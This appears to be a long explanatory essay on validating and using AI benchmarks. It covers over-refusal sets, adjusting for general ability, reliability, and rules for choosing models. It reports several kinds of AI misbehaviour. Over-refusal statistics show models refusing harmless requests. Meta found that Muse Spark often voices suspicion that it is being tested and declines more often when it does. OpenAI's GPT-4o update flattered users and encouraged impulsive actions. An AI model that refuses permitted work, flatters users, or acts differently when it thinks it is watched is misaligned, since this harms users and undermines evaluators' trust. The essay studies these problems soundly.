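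General ability doesn't explain the difference. In the relabelling test, the over-refusal set OR-Bench agreed much more closely with other over-refusal sets than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks, by 0.52 to 0.62.

An over-refusal set provides a good deal of new information, because at a correlation of −0.42 one ranking accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. Opposite rankings alone would not prove that the two sets measure different things. If the correlation were −1, both would measure caution, and the second set would add only a change of sign.

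Other studies differ on how general the trade-off is. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.84) between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no relation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

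*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. Across 72 models, the correlation between safety violations and over-refusal was only −0.10, but it was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. A model's refusals depend both on how cautious it is and on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Models in one family may differ mainly in caution, which would produce a trade-off between violations and over-refusal. Differences between families in how well models recognize harmful requests could hide that trade-off when all the models are compared together.

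Over-refusal sets can also produce different rankings. *SSP-Bench* reports a slightly negative correlation (a Kendall's tau of −0.16) between its own ranking and that of XSTest, an older set. Anyone choosing between such sets should check which one's requests are most like those of their own users.

### Removing general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so scores on a new set may correlate with scores on an existing test simply because both reflect general ability. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size, so size explains some of the correlation but far from all of it.

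Statisticians often explain this kind of agreement with factors, hidden quantities that they infer from the scores. Kearns's simplest analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. His preferred version takes model size into account and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. He attributes such improvements to separating size from ability, but the S-shaped version without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the second factor seems to come from the choice of curve. His preferred version also predicted scores on new tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the gain was not statistically significant.

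*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already shown why general ability matters for claims about safety. The term means presenting improvements in general capability as progress in safety. To detect it, Ren and colleagues put the scores from a dozen capability benchmarks on a common scale and combined them into the weighted sum that varied most between models. For chat models, this sum captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then correlated this sum with scores on safety benchmarks.

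The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. A company could therefore raise its score on either alignment measure just by training a more capable model.

To remove general ability, calculate a general score for each model from benchmarks other than the new set. Then find how much the new set x and another test y of the same ability still agree among models with the same general score g. If r is the correlation between two measures, the adjusted correlation is

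(r_xy − r_xg · r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

Suppose x and y correlate at 0.7. If each correlates at 0.8 with the general score, the adjusted correlation is only 0.17, so nearly all their agreement comes from general ability. If each correlates at only 0.5 with the general score, the adjusted correlation is 0.6, which is much better evidence of a separate ability.

The same adjustment can show where individual models do unusually well or badly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated one capability number for each of 179 models and used these numbers to predict the models' scores on 38 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies favour different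 abilities.

Adjusting for the general score can also remove too much. If following context helps on most benchmarks, the general score partly reflects that ability, and the adjustment removes that part. It is therefore best to report the correlation before and after adjusting.

### Noise and incoherent concepts

A low correlation with existing benchmarks may be poor evidence that a set measures a new ability. A set that scored models by coin flips would have almost no correlation with any benchmark, so it would look distinct even though it measured no ability. Ren and colleagues likewise warn that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good.

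The makers of a set should therefore report its reliability first, meaning how closely a repeat of the test would reproduce the same scores. One way to estimate it is to split the 200 library pairs randomly in half and correlate the models' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75.

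Dividing the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without measurement noise. For example, the benchmark might have a reliability of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.4 with the new set.

| Reliability of the new set | Observed correlation | Estimate without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

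In the first case, the set probably measures something different from the benchmark. In the second, it may be a poor measure of almost the same thing.

A reliable set can still measure more than one ability. If half its items tested exceptions to rules and half tested irony, it might rank models the same way every time. Correlating models' scores on the exception items with their scores on the irony items, rather than correlating scores on random halves, would reveal that the set mixes two abilities.

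But a useful measure can have parts that don't agree. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up scores for five signs that need not rise and fall together, and it is useful because a low total shows that a baby may need help. Safety concepts may also have several parts, so weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately. If a benchmark's makers also publish a total, they should show that it predicts something people care about.

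Criterion validity matters most here. For the library set, one could send the same sample of real customer requests to several models and have people count how often each model overlooks an exception. Models that score lower on the set should overlook more exceptions, even among models of similar general ability.

Few benchmarks have this kind of support. Only 31.2% of those Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Even a strong correlation with another test is only a partial substitute. Ho and colleagues' capability score closely follows (R² of 0.85) the research organisation METR's estimates of time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. But METR's tasks are also a test, so this agreement doesn't show how often a model will fail its users.

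## Using the set to compare and choose models

Once there is good evidence that the library pairs measure attention to exceptions, people can report a model's score on them beside its benchmark score, choose models by that score, or train a model on similar items. Selection pressure increases in that order. Reporting the score affects models only if a reader acts on it. Choosing by the score favours whichever model does best on these particular items, and training changes the model to raise the score.

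### Reporting the gap

A report should give the two scores separately, because a combined figure hides the gap between them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) does this for classifiers with known shortcuts. The paper groups the images or texts in each dataset by both the right answer and the shortcut. In the waterbirds dataset, for example, one group shows water birds on land. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. The table gives the paper's results for ordinary training.

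| Dataset | Shortcut | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour in celebrity portraits) | Sex of the person | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The report should also say where the items came from. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 multiple-choice questions about photographs with a misleading feature, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the final set, level with the worst of 15 models. On 1,240 artificial images with the same misleading features, it scored 47.0% and came third. Anyone who saw only the first result would think GPT-4o was unusually prone to shortcuts.

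### Three rules for choosing

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Benchmark | Library pairs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 92% | 55% |
| Y | 89% | 71% |
| Z | 84% | 80% |

The benchmark alone favours X. Adding the library set can change the choice, but the result depends on the rule.

| Rule | Choice | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Require 70% on the pairs, then take the highest benchmark score | Y | Scores are close to the minimum, or developers try many versions |
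| Take the highest weighted sum | X, Y or Z | A high benchmark score makes up for a failure that users can't accept |
| Take the model whose lowest score is highest | Z | The worst group is small, mislabelled or harder for everyone |

A minimum threshold suits an ability that users can't do without. The developers of Paritok-4B used such a threshold to choose their checkpoint. But a model just below the threshold can pass by chance. A model that would get 68% of all possible pairs right has about a 30% chance of reaching 70% on a sample of 200. If a developer tries ten such versions and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly pass. Requiring a score two standard errors above 70%, or about 76%, prevents most of these false passes but would also reject Y.

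With a weighted sum, the choice of model depends on the weights. X wins if the library pairs count for less than about 16% of the total, Y wins if they count for between about 16% and 36%, and Z wins if they count for more. With equal weights, the pairs largely decide the result, because the three models' scores span 25 points on the pairs but only 8 on the benchmark. A weighted sum makes most sense when someone can estimate how often each kind of error occurs in use and how much harm it does.

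Worst-group accuracy is appropriate when a model must serve every group well, but it is sensitive to noise because it keeps only the lowest score. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of eight groups, and the test has 25 items per group. Its lowest group score will average about 69%, even though it has no weak group. Comparing it with a model tested on larger groups would therefore underrate it. Improvement outside the worst group also doesn't raise the score, so a single group with faulty labels can determine which model is chosen.

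### How the validation data changed the results

Research on image and text classifiers shows how much the choice of validation data can matter. Sagawa and colleagues used a training method called group DRO to improve worst-group accuracy. At first it helped little on CelebA and MultiNLI, because the networks had already learned almost every training item in every group. When they also stopped training early, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than without early stopping, so choosing by average accuracy would have meant rejecting the early-stopped version on all three datasets.

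Later work suggests that much of the benefit can come from validation rather than training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on these three datasets and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and chose the settings and checkpoint using a validation set with group labels. They then chose again using only average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data, averaged over the four datasets.

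| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Discarding items until the groups are equal in size | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Choosing models by average accuracy lowered the scores of the seven methods by 10 to 24 points. Ordinary training with group labels only in the validation set scored about 8 points higher than group DRO with labels only in the training set. Choosing by average accuracy also changed the ranking of the methods, so that discarding items beat group DRO.

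On waterbirds, ordinary training reached 85.5% on the worst group in this study, compared with 60.0% in the earlier one. The two studies differ in other ways, but careful selection probably explains much of the improvement. This is encouraging for developers because a validation set needs far fewer labels than a training set. But labeling the groups requires someone to already suspect the shortcut, and researchers knew about the shortcuts in all four datasets.

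*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that the choice of validation data can also change the ranking of methods designed for data from new sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for stable cues, ranked eighth by average accuracy when they chose settings using held-out data from the training sources, but second when they used validation data from the test source.

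IRM's apparent success came almost entirely from Colored MNIST, the digits whose colour shortcut reverses in the test data. IRM's accuracy there rose from 51.8% to 70.2%, while that of ordinary training rose from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM came last in the published figures even with validation data from the test source. Averaged over all the datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than about a point under any of the selection procedures that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried. The validation data therefore showed which method handled the colour reversal, but gave little reason to prefer that method elsewhere.

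### What reuse costs

The best of several scores on a small set is inflated by luck, just as the best of several Chatbot Arena ratings is. Suppose 50 equally good models each answer 200 items, and each model is right 80% of the time. The standard deviation per item is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4, so the standard error of each score is 0.4/√200, or 2.8 points. The best of the 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 86% even though it is no better than the rest.

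| Models compared | Inflation with 200 items | Inflation with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 6.4 points | 2.8 points |

These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. If the models tend to fail on the same items, so that their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for 50 models and 200 items falls to about 4.5 points.

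The winner is usually better than average when the models differ in true ability. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer of 50 models will appear to lead the average by about 9 points, of which about 5 reflect true ability. Choosing a model by its score on the set is still worthwhile, but the winning score is a poor estimate of how the model will do later.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on items that played no part in the choice. Holding back part of the set until the choice is final provides these items without anyone having to write more later. This works only if the developer accepts the result. A developer who rejects the winner because of its score on the held-back items and then tries the runner-up has started using those items to choose a model too.

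Limiting the number of tests helps only modestly. With 200 items, testing 20 equally good models instead of 50 reduces the inflation from 6.4 points to 5.3. When choosing settings with data from the test source, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only 20 queries per method and ruled out choosing among checkpoints. They also kept the items for choosing settings separate from those for the final score, which matters more than the limit. As an alternative to a limit, they mention adding random noise to each score before showing it to the developer, an idea from Dwork and colleagues. The noise makes it harder to tune a model to the quirks of individual items, but it also hides small real differences.

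### When a model recognises a public test

Even a set used only for reporting can lose value once it is public, because later models may have been trained on text about it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives some evidence of this. Muse Spark is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Meta used another model to search that reasoning for signs that Muse Spark suspected the task was a test of its behaviour.

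The report's summary gives a rate of 19.8% on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones, while a later section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. Either way, such remarks were about ten or more times as common on the public tests. The rate was 36% on DeceptionBench, a public test of whether models deceive, and 0.2% on Meta's own test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too readily. Meta suggests that the model may have read about the public tests in training, or that the internal ones seemed more realistic. The tests also cover different subjects, so the difference may not be entirely due to some being public and others internal.

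A model's remark that it may be being tested matters only if the model then behaves differently. On AbstentionBench, which checks whether models decline questions they can't answer, Muse Spark correctly declined 82% of the time when it had voiced this suspicion and 57% when it had not. As Meta acknowledges, this doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. An obviously unanswerable question might make a model both more suspicious and more likely to decline. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have raised the overall score by only about 2 points, because it appeared in 8.5% of the answers. But a model may also recognise a test without saying so, in which case this calculation could miss part of the effect.

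In these tests of behaviour, a model that recognises the test may also recognise the answer its developers want. The library pairs are less vulnerable to this, since knowing that a question is a test doesn't reveal when the library closes. A model could still memorise the pairs, so sealed items are useful for both kinds of set.

### Training on the set

A developer who finds a weakness may want to correct it through training. Yang and colleagues tried this with two open models that answer questions about images. They trained the models on some of the 124 shortcuts and tested them on the rest. Each cell in the table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2 11B, then for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

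| Extra training | Photographs with new shortcuts | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6%, 35.2% | 73.4%, 81.2% |
| Real photographs with shortcuts | 59.2%, 45.6% | 66.5%, 81.4% |
| Artificial images with shortcuts | 80.0%, 78.4% | 56.8%, 67.2% |
| Artificial images and ordinary photographs | 71.2%, 64.8% | 64.7%, 74.5% |

Training on artificial images roughly doubled accuracy on new shortcuts but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data reduced both the loss and the gain. The test contained only about 25 of the original photographs with shortcuts, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain, but both models clearly improved.

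Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that they had previously relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary photographs. The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would work on the shortcut images because the most obvious cue in each one points to a wrong answer. That habit would also help with new shortcuts, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the models on pairs of images with and without the misleading feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

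Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading cues are in use. Based on the table, training on artificial images raises overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of questions contain such a cue for Llama, or about 24% for Qwen. When Yang and colleagues searched nearly 56,000 benchmark questions, people confirmed only 194 cases in which a shortcut had probably misled GPT-4o. Other questions may have contained misleading cues that did no harm, but the total share is probably far below 24%. The trade can be avoided, since training on real photographs with shortcuts raised Qwen's accuracy on new photographs of that kind by about 10 points without lowering its accuracy on ordinary ones.

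After such training, the developer needs new items to measure the ability, preferably from a different source. The model may score high on the old set only because it has learned that set's pattern, as the experiments with HANS showed.

### An update released without the right test

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

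The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

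The training had probably encouraged sycophancy too. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who can prefer agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Like the votes for Llama 4's experimental version, the ratings showed what people liked in a short exchange but were a poor guide to what would serve them well.

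An auxiliary validation set for sycophancy might have supported the testers' doubts strongly enough to stop the release, but only if OpenAI had been willing to act on the results. The company already tested for hallucination and deception, but it had used those tests mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

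A model could pass a threshold for sycophancy alone by disagreeing with everyone. Meta's internal test therefore also measures how often a model pushes back when the user is right. Without extended reasoning, Muse Spark was sycophantic in 62.9% of cases and pushed back wrongly in 8.3%. GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, was sycophantic less often (47.6%) but pushed back wrongly more often (13.4%). A release rule should limit both errors, just as a test of refusals should include harmless requests.

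### Whether side tests can change incentives

Kalai and colleagues argue that a few hallucination tests won't be enough while the main evaluations still reward guessing, so the scoring of those evaluations must change. They also cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to become widely used.

The earlier example supports them. The guesser beat the abstaining model by 64 to 60 under right-or-wrong grading, but lost by 28 to 60 with a penalty of one point per error. If a leaderboard averages nine right-or-wrong benchmarks like this with one that penalises errors, the guesser wins by 60.4 to 60. The side test shows a 32-point gap, but the guesser's four-point leads on the other nine benchmarks outweigh it.

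The objection is weaker when the test is used as a threshold. If a developer refuses to release any model that scores below 50 on the test with penalties, the model that guesses is rejected, no matter how many other benchmarks it leads. A hospital or company choosing a model can apply the same rule even if no leaderboard changes.

But a threshold works only if someone enforces it, and a developer whose customers look mainly at leaderboards has a reason to set it low. Among the models that pass, right-or-wrong scores also still favour the one that guesses most. Kalai and colleagues are therefore right that changing the main scores, unlike adding a side test, would reward better abstention in every model that competes on them.

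A side test can still show what to change in the main benchmark. In the earlier example, the careless model led because only 40 of 1,000 questions depended on a small detail. Developers could use the results from a side test of such questions to work out how many to add to the benchmark. About 20 more would put the careful model narrowly ahead.
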